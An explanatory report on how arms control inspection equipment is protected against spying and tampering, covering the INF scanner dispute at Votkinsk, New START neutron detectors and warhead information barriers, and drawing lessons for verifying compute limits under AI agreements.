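# Security of verification equipment in arms control and its lessons for monitoring AI agreements

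## Why must two rivals trust the same inspection equipment?

Verification equipment is the hardware inspectors use to check whether a state is keeping an arms control agreement, such as radiation detectors, scanners, cameras and seals. Most of it operates inside the inspected state's buildings, among people who may have reasons to defeat it. The host is the state or operator whose facility is inspected, and the inspector is the state or body that checks compliance. Both have to rely on the same equipment even though they don't trust each other.

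The best-known inspector is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based body with ties to the United Nations. Its safeguards are checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2025, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The United States and Russia have also inspected each other directly, most recently under New START, a 2010 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, as Liang reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026), but its inspection rules still show what the two rivals once accepted.

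Inspectors need equipment because they cannot tell by looking how enriched a batch of uranium is, or whether an object on the front of a missile is a warhead or the harmless item the host declares it to be. IAEA inspectors can draw on over a hundred types of equipment to establish the form, isotopic composition and quantity of nuclear material. They usually choose three to five hand-held pieces per inspection, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Equipment*. Refuelling a reactor can take weeks, so the IAEA leaves cameras and radiation detectors to record it instead of keeping an inspector there throughout.

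### Spying and spoofing

The host fears that the equipment will reveal more than the two sides agreed to. A detector meant only to confirm that a warhead is present, for example, might keep a full record of its radiation. Soviet officials had a similar worry about the X-ray scanner that American inspectors brought to the missile plant at Votkinsk. The inspector fears spoofing, in which the host makes the equipment give a false reading by altering it or feeding it a false signal.

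Good spoofing is hard to notice. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a host that knows the hour of an inspection and makes the detector over-count by a tenth during that hour only. The host can then present a weapon with a tenth of its fissile material missing, and over many weapons it can build up a secret reserve while appearing to honour the treaty. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) warns that performance tests will miss this kind of tampering. It uses the term "hidden switch" for any feature that makes a device behave correctly under test but give altered results in real use.

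Authentication is the process by which the inspector gains confidence that the equipment works as specified and that nobody has altered it. Vavrek and colleagues caution that this differs from the meaning in everyday computer security, where authentication is a check of a user's identity, such as a password. Certification is the process by which the host gains confidence that the equipment is safe to operate near weapons and neither stores nor transmits secrets. Specialists also differ on what "authentication" covers. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001), written by a US government working group, notes that the IAEA uses "authentication" for the validity of data and "vulnerability assessment" for the check on equipment. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, uses "authentication" for both, since a trustworthy detector is of little use if someone can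 change its data afterwards.

The two sides hold the equipment to different standards. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) write that a host wants total confidence in certification, while an inspector wants only "appropriate" confidence in authentication. This makes sense because nobody can take back a leaked warhead design, whereas an inspector who doubts one reading may have other evidence to compare it with. But MacArthur and colleagues add that the asymmetry is partly only apparent, because either side can veto the equipment's design.

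### The path of one detector

New START's rules for neutron detectors show these fears in practice. The treaty limited warheads, and a host might declare that an object on a missile or bomber was not a warhead. Plutonium gives off neutrons, so the host could prove its claim with a neutron count. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* gave the formula. The host's escort measured the natural background twice and averaged the results to get B. The threshold was B + 4√B, rounded up, and both sides accepted the object as non-nuclear if its reading was no higher. With a background of 100 counts, the threshold was 140. Chance variation in such a count is roughly its square root, so background alone would very rarely exceed the threshold. A high background raises the threshold and can let a weak source go undetected, so the escort had to find another spot if the background averaged more than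 450 counts.

Either side could supply the detector, though the host could use its own only if both governments agreed. Suppose the detector was American and the host was Russia.

The radiation detection equipment started out in an American laboratory, out of Russian sight, where an inspector could most easily build in a recorder or transmitter. Under START I, the 1991 predecessor to New START, both governments had tried to limit this opportunity by agreeing on the exact contents of the kit. The list in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* includes the detector's design, the model of its counter, and even ten plastic bags for bad weather.

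Before first use, the United States had to provide one item of each model for purchase or examination, and Russia then had 30 days to accept or refuse it. Russia could study that sample without Americans present. Altering the sample would gain Russia little if it never went into service, but close study might show how to defeat other units of the same model later. A clean sample also gave Russia little assurance that the next unit from the same workshop would be clean.

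The equipment therefore went through a further examination at the point of entry, where inspection teams arrived in the country. The Americans brought between one and three sets, and Russian technicians had up to eight hours to examine them, compared with five days under START I. The technicians could partly dismantle the equipment, as long as they did no damage and Americans watched. Vavrek and colleagues consider certification a prime opportunity for the host to tamper, because it can involve such close access to the equipment, but here the Americans' presence made tampering difficult.

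The sets then stayed in Russia, in American containers inside a secure room. This was the weak point because, although both sides had to be present whenever anyone opened the store, the only people near the equipment between visits worked for the host. Its security then depended on the containers and their seals. The annex calls the containers "tamper-proof", but specialists use the more modest term "tamper-indicating device" for a seal, tag or enclosure that shows when someone has interfered, without necessarily stopping them. One IAEA metal seal, described in the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, has unique markings on its inside, which the agency records beforehand and examines again when the seal comes back. Vavrek and colleagues, however, assume that a host state will be able to defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace.

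When an inspection team landed, it examined the containers, chose one set of equipment (or used a fresh set it had brought) and had up to four hours to test it. Inspectors placed a small neutron source of known strength against the detector and took two readings, which could differ by no more than 30 percent of their average. The detector's sensitivity then had to be within 15 percent of the laboratory's figure. These wide tolerances suit an instrument that only has to detect whether neutrons are present. The tests would expose a broken detector or a crude alteration, but not a hidden switch. Vavrek and colleagues found little or no testing of the counter's internal software in the New START procedure.

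The inspectors repeated the check at the missile base. After that, the Russian escort handled the detector. The inspectors chose the point on the object and said where the detector should stand, between seven centimetres and two metres away, and the escort put it there and took the readings. Both sides were watching, so this was probably the hardest time to alter anything.

Afterwards the set went back into storage. Inspectors took home any set that no longer worked, along with an unused spare they had brought. Their own laboratory can examine a detector thoroughly, but the examination is reliable only if the host has had no chance to remove evidence of tampering. Malicious code might also delete itself after the measurement. Vavrek and colleagues therefore want the host to return equipment immediately after the measurement, and suggest running an extra test beforehand if the treaty permits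 it. The host, in turn, worries that anything the device has recorded will leave the country with it. This is a minor concern for a neutron counter that has measured a harmless object, but a greater one for a device that has measured a real warhead. Tolk rules out sending equipment to an outside laboratory once it has measured a sensitive item.

The roles were reversed for one instrument, the satellite navigation receiver, which the host supplied and inspectors used to confirm that they were at the right missile silo. The inspectors tested two receivers at known locations and sealed them in a case, which the escort kept until the group reached the silo. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities*, if the inspectors found the seal broken, they noted it in their report and continued the inspection. How a government responds to evidence from a tamper-indicating device is a political decision.

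### Who has it last

At each handover, the side receiving the equipment wants to finish with a private check, in case the other side has added something. The host wants to certify it after the inspector last handles it, and the inspector wants to authenticate it after the host does. MacArthur and colleagues summarize the conflict in their slides as "Can't both have it last." If one side checks the equipment in private, the other can't rule out tampering, so it loses whatever confidence it had already gained in the equipment.

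Under one proposal for equipment both rivals can trust, they design the system together and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then randomly picks one copy for the inspection and at least one other to take home and dismantle, while the rest stay under joint seal as spares. If the copies really are identical, what the inspector learns from the dismantled one also holds for the one in use, which the inspector has never handled in private. Finally, both sides test the chosen copy together and use it.

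Suppose the host has secretly altered m of n copies, the inspector randomly picks one to use and another to dismantle, and dismantling a copy always exposes a change. The host succeeds if the inspector uses an altered copy and dismantles a clean one, which has a probability of m(n − m) ÷ (n(n − 1)). With ten copies, the host's chance of success is highest when it alters five, at 28 percent, but its chance of exposure is then 50 percent. If it alters only one, both chances fall to 10 percent. If it alters one copy in each of ten separate batches, the chance of exposure at least once rises to about 65 percent.

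Whether such odds deter a host depends on how much it minds being caught. Cryptographers use the term covert adversary for a party that will cheat only if it expects to escape detection. Much of arms control verification assumes a host of this kind, one that wants to cheat and still keep the benefits of the treaty. A state that does not mind exposure has no need to tamper with a detector, because it can refuse to admit the inspectors.

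Random selection is also laborious, because somebody has to guard every copy to make sure they all stay identical. MacArthur and colleagues concede that the process "can be cumbersome and expensive". Kouzes and colleagues expected the cost of authentication to rise faster than the confidence it brings, which can approach 100 percent but never reach it.

### When the reading itself is secret

Both sides could read the neutron counts taken under New START. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) explains that confirming an object is a genuine warhead requires measuring its radiation signatures, which reveal much more and which states regard as extremely sensitive. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that processes the secret measurement and shows only an agreed result, such as a green light for a pass or a red light for a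 fail.

An information barrier has to protect the host's secrets and convince the inspector that its results are genuine. MacArthur and Wolford (2001), in *Information Barriers and Authentication*, point out that either task is straightforward alone. Strict access control would protect the secrets, and letting the inspector watch every signal would settle the doubts. Doing both is hard because the barrier hides the data an inspector would use to check whether the results are genuine. In *Arms Control, Disarmament Verification and Authentication*, a talk from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Nicholas, MacArthur and Budlong Sylvester asked, "Why should the monitors believe the red/green lights?" They listed the measurement problem as done and said that a toolkit existed for certification, but they were still working on authentication. Vavrek and colleagues still described it as an open problem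 in 2024.

### Chips in place of plutonium

Proposals for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) face the same difficulty in data centres. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips, working together for weeks or months in buildings with heavy power and cooling supplies. Would-be treaty designers tend to start with compute, the processing power used to train and run models, much as nuclear agreements start with plutonium and enriched uranium. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, whereas chips are physical objects that come from a small number of manufacturers and that an inspector can count.

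Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but the racks look the same whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, an inspector would need equipment in or beside the data centre, close to the host's code, its customers' data and its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The host would fear that the equipment was copying the weights, and the inspector would fear that the host had doctored the record of the work. The equipment would have to stay in place for months or years, like the detectors in the Russian storeroom, but it would run all the time. One of the rivals might well have designed the chips inside it.

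## How did missile treaties deal with fears that inspection equipment would spy?

In March 1990, Soviet officials refused to let American inspectors X-ray a missile leaving the factory at Votkinsk, although the two governments had agreed on the scanner less than three months earlier. The inspectors were there under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles by May 1991, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

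The treaty also banned making new ones. To check this, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates, or portals, of one factory in the other country around the clock for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence but not enter the plant. The United States in particular had insisted on portal monitoring, according to the National Academies Press' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*.

### Two missiles, twenty centimetres apart

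The Votkinsk factory had once assembled the SS-20, a banned missile with three warheads, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official US history hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, both missiles travelled in canisters of similar size and weight, inside similar railcars, and even their first stages looked alike. But the SS-25 had three stages rather than two, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long, compared with 2.87 metres on the SS-20. The Americans worried that an SS-20 might leave the factory in an SS-25 canister, and measuring the outside of the canister would not reveal the swap.

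Soviet negotiators proposed letting the inspectors use imaging devices. The treaty also let the Americans pick a missile at random, eight times a year, and have its canister opened so they could look inside. The scanner would check every missile, and the random openings would deter cheating.

The American scanner, CargoScan, was a large X-ray machine beside a rail spur at the factory gate. A cable pulled the railcar past a narrow beam at 15 to 18 centimetres per second. Each pixel of the image covered about 7 millimetres of the missile, so a 20-centimetre difference would span more than twenty pixels.

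### A picture with the middle left out

An X-ray of the whole missile would have shown much more than the length of one stage. The two governments limited the scan in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed on 21 December 1989. Inspectors could image the straight-sided part of the second stage and a small margin at each end, 339 centimetres in all. Within that length they could see only two strips, along the top and bottom of the missile, while a band 139 centimetres wide along the centre was hidden. The strips showed where the straight wall of the motor casing met its curved ends, which was enough to determine the length of the stage.

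Soviet staff helped enforce these limits. They marked the points on the railcar where the beam should go on and off, supplied the figures for setting the height of the X-ray detectors, and could shield the rest of the missile. They also attached small radiation sensors to the railcar, inside and outside the permitted zone. Both sides read the sensors after the scan, kept them in joint custody, and tested two at random before each use. The Americans had to give notice before switching the machine on, even for a test, and Soviet staff could measure the beam with their own instruments.

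If the scan went outside the zone, the inspectors had to erase the data from the machine's memory while Soviet staff watched, and then start again. Acceptable images stayed at the portal permanently. An inspector and a Soviet escort signed two paper copies of each image, which went into a monthly report.

The memorandum also had a rule for breakdowns. If the inspectors could not repair the scanner within four hours, the missile could leave without a scan. But if the Soviets had caused the fault, the missile had to stay until the scanner worked. This encouraged the Americans to maintain the scanner and removed any reason for the Soviets to break it.

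CargoScan stood in a compound where Americans lived and worked around the clock. They ran it themselves and could calibrate it daily, so they had less reason to fear tampering than with a New START neutron detector, which spent months in a Russian storeroom between inspections. The remaining worries about CargoScan were mostly on the Soviet side.

### The railcar in the shed

CargoScan was late. According to the official history, by June 1989, a year after the treaty took effect, Soviet officials had not yet approved its technical documents and Soviet engineers had not finished its buildings. The Americans still had to ship and test the equipment, and Soviet officials then had to approve the machine and its operating procedures. Work sped up that summer, and the main modules were in place by mid-November. The X-ray source followed in January 1990, after the memorandum was signed. American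 experts then tested the system and declared it ready.

The memorandum had left some details open, however. The two sides had three months after installation to finish testing two types of sensor for monitoring the edges of the beam. At installation, they also had to agree on criteria for judging whether the machine was working properly if an image came out badly. These unsettled details may help explain why the Americans considered the scanner ready while the Soviet side did not.

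In late February, Soviet officials objected to the storage of data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the X-ray safety procedures. The official history does not explain the objection to tape, but tape is easier to copy in bulk than a signed sheet of paper. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American site commander, answered each point by citing the treaty and the memorandum, but he did not persuade the Soviet officials.

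Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors at the gate, wrote 25 years later in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the Soviet side worried about what the powerful X-rays would do to the missile's solid fuel and what design details they might reveal. The objections therefore mixed a fear of accidents with a fear of spying, and certification has to deal with both.

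On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory. The Americans measured the canister by hand and asked for a scan, but the Soviet officials refused to move the railcar into the scanner. Both sides agreed to put the railcar in a nearby inspection building while their governments discussed the problem, and it stayed there for eight days.

On the evening of 9 March, Soviet plant officials announced that the railcar was leaving and that more would follow without scans. Peterson declared that the Soviet side had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviet side to open the canister, which it did. Later that day two more railcars left, and the inspectors could only measure them by hand. Secretary of State James Baker protested to Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze.

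The two governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days reviewing the scanner's procedures and technical problems with the people who worked there. They agreed on changes, and by the end of March the Americans were scanning missiles.

The two accounts agree on the main events but differ in tone and some details. The official history calls the Soviet departure from the procedure "extremely serious". Lifflander describes inspectors and guards watching the railcar together and tossing a football around, with the guards' rifles on the floor. He rejects a press report that guards had drawn pistols on the Americans. He also says the United States classed the incident as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation, and he leaves out the two other railcars. He had reason to stress the goodwill, because he was urging later leaders to recover the spirit of cooperation.

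The accounts also differ on when the request to open the canister was made. According to the official history, Peterson asked after the Soviet side had announced that the missile was leaving. In Lifflander's version, the request came first, and the Soviet side renewed its demand to let the missile go once the Americans had looked inside. The opening was therefore either an attempt to salvage some evidence or a step towards a compromise. Using flashlights, the inspectors saw three stages, as expected of an SS-25.

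Lifflander also describes political and financial pressures. Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty were using the scanner's delay to argue that nobody could verify peace. The factory faced fines from the Soviet Defence Ministry for late deliveries. Its managers told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, for help paying them.

### What settled the dispute

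Neither account specifies the agreed changes. The official history calls them "technical and operational steps" and adds that the scanner could still operate as the memorandum required. The experts needed five days, and scanning began within about three weeks of the standoff, so they probably changed procedures and settings rather than redesigning the machine.

Opening the canister helped contain the dispute, because it gave the Americans good evidence that the missile they had been guarding was legal. But such openings could not have replaced the scanner for long, because the treaty allowed only eight a year. The Americans also had no comparable evidence about the two railcars that left afterwards.

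Both governments also had strong reasons to settle. They were negotiating START I, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and its negotiators were studying the INF inspections closely. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) recounts that the United States had already told the Soviets that no START agreement was possible unless they corrected their violation at Krasnoyarsk, where they had built a radar in a location that an earlier treaty prohibited. Shevardnadze eventually admitted the violation, and in 1990 the US government reported "an encouraging change" in the Soviet approach to compliance.

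Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, reach a similar conclusion from other disputes. They find that technical talks can make a political settlement possible, but work best when both sides want to avoid a political fight. In one of their cases, the United States complained to Russia in 2013 that a new cruise missile, the 9M729, violated the INF Treaty. Russia denied any violation and went on to deploy the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Ford notes that the two sides had resolved all the treaty's early problems.

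The comparison is imperfect because the later dispute was about a weapon Russia wanted to keep, while the CargoScan dispute was about how to check a missile that appeared to be legal. Still, it suggests that political will mattered most in 1990. The technical changes let Soviet officials accept the scanner without giving up their objections, and the open canister left less at risk while the experts talked.

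### The host's veto

The same memorandum gave the host wide powers over everything else the inspectors brought. At the point of entry, the host could bar any item that was not on the agreed list or that could "perform functions unconnected with the inspection requirements". The host did not have to show that anyone had misused the item or meant to. The lead inspector could argue for the item, but if the host's escort still disagreed, it could not be taken to the inspection site. Both team leaders then wrote down their views and sent them to their authorities. Even after equipment had been installed at the factory gate, the host could stop its use and have it removed from the country.

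Almost any computer can do something unconnected with an inspection, so a host acting in bad faith could have used this test to block nearly everything. To limit disputes, the two governments listed the permitted equipment, in most cases by manufacturer and model. The Votkinsk list included the X-ray source, the printers, the tape drives and a Xerox fax machine. The radios that inspectors carried on fence patrols could work on only one agreed frequency, and the host could examine them at any time.

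Shipments to the factory gates followed a set routine:

- The inspecting side sent an inventory at least ten days ahead, stating what each container held and where the main items would go.
- The host examined the cargo, and inspectors could watch.
- If this happened at the point of entry, both sides sealed the repacked cargo and checked the seals together when it reached the site.
- Installation could begin once both sides had signed a joint inventory.
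- The host received the drawings and manuals before the inspectors used them, and could watch the installation, testing and operation.

The rules for neutron detectors also let the host country choose which unit to examine. American inspectors used these detectors at missile bases, again to distinguish SS-25s from SS-20s inside closed canisters. They first had to bring three detectors into the Soviet Union. The Soviet side chose one to buy and had 30 days to study it before deciding whether to allow the model. This prevented the Americans from steering the Soviets towards a specially prepared clean sample.

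The two sides also needed a reference measurement. The Americans picked two missiles of each type from groups of nine, and Soviet staff measured the neutrons around them while the Americans watched. The Americans then had one canister of each type opened to confirm that it held the right missile. At later inspections, they accepted a missile as an SS-25 if every reading was within 50 percent of the SS-25 reference. Otherwise the host had to open the canister. Even when all the readings matched, the inspectors could choose one canister at each site for the host to open as a check on the instrument, as at Votkinsk.

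The detectors stayed at the point of entry between inspections, in "tamper-proof" containers. The memorandum used this term to mean only that the containers carried the inspectors' own locks and seals, and the seals could be as simple as tamper-indicating tape. If either side found signs of interference on all the containers, the inspectors used a detector they had brought, after the host had examined it.

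### When the Americans were the hosts

The Soviet inspectors at a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, had much simpler equipment than the Americans at Votkinsk. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that they had four television cameras to the Americans' 28. They measured vehicles with a long black-and-white striped pole, while the Americans used an infrared scanner connected to a computer.

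Soviet inspectors also worked without an X-ray scanner. The memorandum let them look inside any vehicle large enough to carry the longest stage of the banned Pershing II missile and measure any missile stages inside. Either side could end this arrangement by giving notice, and the Soviet Union would then have nine months to install a scanner. Its inspectors could keep looking inside vehicles until the nine months ended or the scanner was working, whichever came later.

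The American side had secured protections against such a scanner. Its resolution could be no finer than 10 millimetres, which limited the detail it could reveal. Before installing it, the Soviet side would have had to describe the features that prevented it from imaging forbidden parts of a missile and explain how it stored data. As a host, the United States wanted much the same assurances that the Soviet Union sought at Votkinsk.

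### From START I to the end of New START

START I relied less on imaging. Its inspectors also monitored missile factories, but under the treaty's inspection annexes they were to look at each launch canister, measure it and read a serial number that the host had applied. The inspection of a canister ended once its measurements matched the declared type. This was less intrusive than an X-ray but gave inspectors less direct evidence of what was inside.

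The annexes kept the host's veto over equipment and added a clearer procedure for disputes. The host impounded a suspect item and explained why, and nobody could then access the item unless both sides were present. If the two sides still disreed, they recorded their views in a joint document, and their governments could take the matter up through diplomatic channels or in the treaty's commission. The item normally had to leave the country unless the host changed its mind.

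A portable fax machine used in surveys of factory sites came under similarly close control. Both sides had to be present to take it out of storage, and an escort watched while an inspector operated it. The host could check the machine and read the pages before they were sent.

New START kept many of these practices for its neutron detectors, but with a much shorter examination on arrival. The shorter examination was easier to accept because the detectors had a narrow use. Vavrek and colleagues note that the treaty permitted only simple neutron counts, mainly to confirm that nuclear material was absent.

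According to Ford, US compliance reports up to 2020 consistently found Russia in compliance with New START, despite some questions about how it carried out the treaty. But Ritter (2022), in *Sometimes Humanity Gets it Right*, reported that Russia had suspended all inspection activity under the treaty after President Joe Biden called on Russia to resume arms control negotiations. When Vavrek and colleagues wrote in 2024, New START was the only nuclear arms control agreement still in force. After it expired in February 2026, neither country had a treaty right to bring a detector into the other's missile bases.

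## How can a device check a warhead without revealing its design?

Inspectors under the INF Treaty and New START never had to confirm that an object was a real warhead. A future treaty might require this if it limited warheads in storage as well as those on missiles. Without such a check, a host could hand over dummies for dismantlement and keep the real weapons.

### What the radiation reveals

The plutonium and highly enriched uranium in nuclear weapons give off gamma rays and neutrons, which can pass through a sealed container. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so a detector that sorts the rays by energy produces a spectrum showing which isotopes are present and, if the spectrum is sharp enough, in what proportions. Weapon-grade plutonium, for example, contains little plutonium-240 compared with plutonium-239.

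Neutrons help to establish the mass of the plutonium in the container. Plutonium-240 sometimes splits spontaneously and releases several neutrons almost at once. A neutron multiplicity counter records how often neutrons arrive singly, in pairs and in threes. A computer can combine these rates with the isotope ratio from the gamma spectrum to calculate the mass.

But the same data contain information about the weapon's design. A gamma spectrum depends on the isotopes, mass and shape of the object (Kütt and Glaser, 2019, *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*). The layers around the plutonium also absorb some of the radiation, which distorts the spectrum. This distortion can reveal a warhead's internal structure, but it can also make it harder for an inspector to tell a warhead from a fake made of other radioactive material (Mayhew,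 Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*).

Uranium is harder to measure than plutonium because other parts of the weapon easily absorb the weak gamma rays from uranium-235. Some systems therefore fire neutrons or gamma rays into the object to set off fissions they can detect, as Yan and Glaser describe in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. Most of the devices below were built for plutonium.

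### From the detector to the light

An information barrier lets a machine take these measurements without showing them to the inspector. One of the clearest descriptions comes from the Trilateral Initiative, a 1996–2002 project of the United States, Russia and the IAEA. Its experts specified a machine called the AVNG (an "attribute verification system" using neutrons and gamma rays). *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes how it was meant to work.

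A sealed container goes into a shielded enclosure, and the operator closes the door. The shielding stops radio signals from carrying secrets out and stops anyone outside from sending the machine a hidden command. The neutron and gamma detectors then measure the container, preferably simultaneously, so that the secret data stay in memory for less time.

The computers that analyse the data have no hard drives. Their programs sit on chips that nobody can rewrite, and the secret data stay in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The designers also removed every software function the measurement did not need, which left fewer ways for data to leak and less for the inspector to check.

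The software compares each result with an agreed threshold. The answer leaves through a data barrier, a component that lets only agreed signals pass, and only in one direction. The inspector sees a pass or a fail. The operator's only controls are simple switches, whose signals also pass through a data barrier.

A separate device, the security watchdog, monitors the enclosure. If someone breaks into it during a secret measurement, the watchdog cuts the power, which erases the data. The power stays off until the operator takes the system out of its secure mode and a set time has passed.

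The machine also has an open mode for samples that are not secret. In this mode, inspectors can see the full spectrum and the calculated values, and compare them with what they know about the sample. This is useful evidence only if the machine works the same way in both modes, so the designers gave the measuring computers no signal showing which mode was on. The finished AVNG had one computer that controlled the system and received the signals from the door and container sensors, and another that did the measuring (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010, *AVNG Authentication Features*). Data could travel only from the measuring computer to the control computer.

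An inspector still has to establish that the machine matches its drawings. The secrecy also makes faults harder to diagnose. Langner and colleagues report that two American prototypes developed intermittent faults in secure mode that did not occur in open mode, and that the engineers spent a long time looking for the causes because secure mode gave them no diagnostic information. They suggested showing error codes to the host alone, through another data barrier, which would give the inspector one more component to check.

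### Attributes and templates

The AVNG is an attribute system, which checks whether an item has a few agreed properties, such as more than a set mass of plutonium. A template system compares the item's radiation with a stored measurement of a reference item that both sides accept as genuine.

| | Attribute system | Template system |
|---|---|---|
| What the two sides negotiate | The properties and a threshold or range for each | How to choose the reference item and how closely others must match it |
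| Secret data stored between inspections | None | The template |
| Typical measuring time | Up to several hours | A few minutes |
| How a fake might pass | It has the agreed properties but is not a warhead | The reference item was a fake, or someone changed the template |

The time difference comes from the detectors. A template system does not have to work out the mass or isotope ratio, so it can use a simple, low-resolution detector.

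Attributes are hard to choose because the inspector learns something from every passing result. According to Mayhew and colleagues, a range that is too narrow can reveal more than the host intended, while one that is too wide makes the check easier to fool. Nicholas and colleagues add that even the reason for choosing an attribute must not be secret. The United States has disclosed that every American pit (the nuclear core of a weapon) containing plutonium has at least 500 grams of it. A 500-gram threshold would therefore reveal nothing new about an American pit, but 500 grams of plutonium in any other form would also pass.

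Template systems can distinguish one model of warhead from another, and Yan and Glaser write that specialists generally consider them harder to cheat. Nicholas and colleagues note, however, that a host has to fool the system only once, when the template is recorded, because every later copy of the fake will then match. One remedy is to let inspectors pick the reference warhead at random from missiles already in service, where a host is unlikely to keep dummies. The two sides must then store the template, which is itself secret, so that the inspector cannot read it and the host cannot change it.

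Yan and Glaser report broad agreement that templates suit a treaty covering many items of the same type, and attributes suit one covering a mix of items with similar features. A treaty could also use both.

### What ten answers can reveal

Although a single pass-or-fail result reveals little about a warhead's design, an inspector who can change what the device tests for can learn a lot from a series of results. The following example and its figures were invented for this report.

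An inspector who can set the mass threshold before each measurement can work out an item's mass almost exactly from pass/fail answers, even if the barrier works perfectly every time. Suppose the inspector initially knows only that the item contains between 0 and 10 kilograms of plutonium. The item fails at a threshold of 5 kilograms, passes at 2.5 and fails at 3.75, so its mass must be between 2.5 and 3.75 kilograms. Each answer halves the remaining range. After n answers the range is 10 ÷ 2ⁿ kilograms, so ten answers narrow it to about 10 grams.

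For this reason, the two sides fix the thresholds in advance and build them into the device. With one fixed threshold, a perfect device would give the same answer every time, so repeating the measurement would reveal nothing more.

Real instruments vary a little, however. Suppose the threshold is fixed at 2 kilograms and the instrument's random error has a standard deviation of 100 grams. If an item passes 84 times out of 100, its mass is probably about 2.1 kilograms. A careful host would therefore also limit how often inspectors could measure the same item, although repeat measurements are one of the few ways inspectors can check that the machine is consistent.

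### CIVET and TRIS

Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States began developing one of the first information barriers, CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology), in the late 1980s. It had a high-resolution germanium detector and custom software that ran without a general-purpose operating system, and it went through a number of US field trials during the 1990s. Kütt and Glaser class CIVET as an attribute system, while Yan and Glaser list it as a template system. This kind of detector can supply data for either method.

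The best-known template device came from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Since 1994 Sandia's radiation equipment had helped staff at the country's Pantex nuclear weapons plant confirm the identity of pits in closed containers. An arms control version had to keep the data from a foreign inspector. In 1997 Sandia demonstrated one that ran on a laptop, but a laptop would have been hard for anyone to inspect. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes its successor, TRIS.

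TRIS has two computers inside a welded steel case, separated by a thick steel plate. The "red" computer handles the secret spectrum, and the "black" one runs the operator's keypad and small screen. They communicate by light through pinholes in the plate, and once a secret measurement begins they can exchange only numbered codes. The black computer displays a fixed message for each code it receives from the red one.

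The red computer reduces the spectrum to 17 broad energy groups and compares them with the template. It then calculates reduced chi-squared, a single number that measures how far the two sets of counts differ relative to the expected uncertainty. The calculation allows for normal differences between items of the same type, and a score below 4 is a match.

To protect the template, the host and the inspector each supply a random number. The red computer combines the two to create a secret key, signs the template with it, and loses the key when the power goes off. Neither side can work out the key from its own number alone. At a later inspection, TRIS checks the signature before it uses the template, so it would reject a substitute.

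Sandia also gave inspectors ways to check the device itself. They can enter any number they choose, which TRIS combines with all its built-in software to calculate a short value called a hash. This value must match the one from an identical unit whose software the inspectors trust. They can also spend about ten minutes scanning the steel case with an instrument that detects holes and recognises the unique crystal patterns in the welds. The hash does not cover the chips that run the software, where a hidden change is much harder to find.

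According to Yan and Glaser, tests at Pantex showed that TRIS could reliably identify several types of weapon and component. Sandia produced a successor in 2011 and later a *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, which kept the red and black halves. Seager and colleagues assumed that the host would supply the equipment, since protecting the host's secrets came first. They acknowledged that this made it harder to reassure inspectors than under the INF Treaty and START I, under which inspectors brought their own detectors.

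### The Trilateral Initiative

In September 1996 Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, launched the Trilateral Initiative with the United States and Russia. Both countries had more plutonium and highly enriched uranium than their militaries needed. The initiative was meant to let them place the surplus under permanent IAEA monitoring, even while it was still in the form of weapon parts. Existing voluntary agreements allowed a nuclear-armed state to withdraw its material at any time.

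Secrecy was also a legal duty, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire nuclear weapons, and the IAEA's inspectors come from many countries. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) reports that the experts found that every available measurement method could expose weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

The experts also had to decide how much to verify. They considered following warheads from the moment they left their missiles, or confirming that an item had the characteristics of a particular warhead, but judged both too great a security risk. Waiting until the host had melted the parts into a form that was no longer secret would have been slow and expensive. They decided to accept secret items without trying to prove that they came from warheads.

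The AVNG therefore had to determine whether the container held plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below about 0.1, and whether the mass exceeded a threshold agreed for each facility. A green light for each would show that a host had given up a useful amount of weapon-grade plutonium, but not that it had given up a weapon. The experts ran out of time to develop a similar method for uranium.

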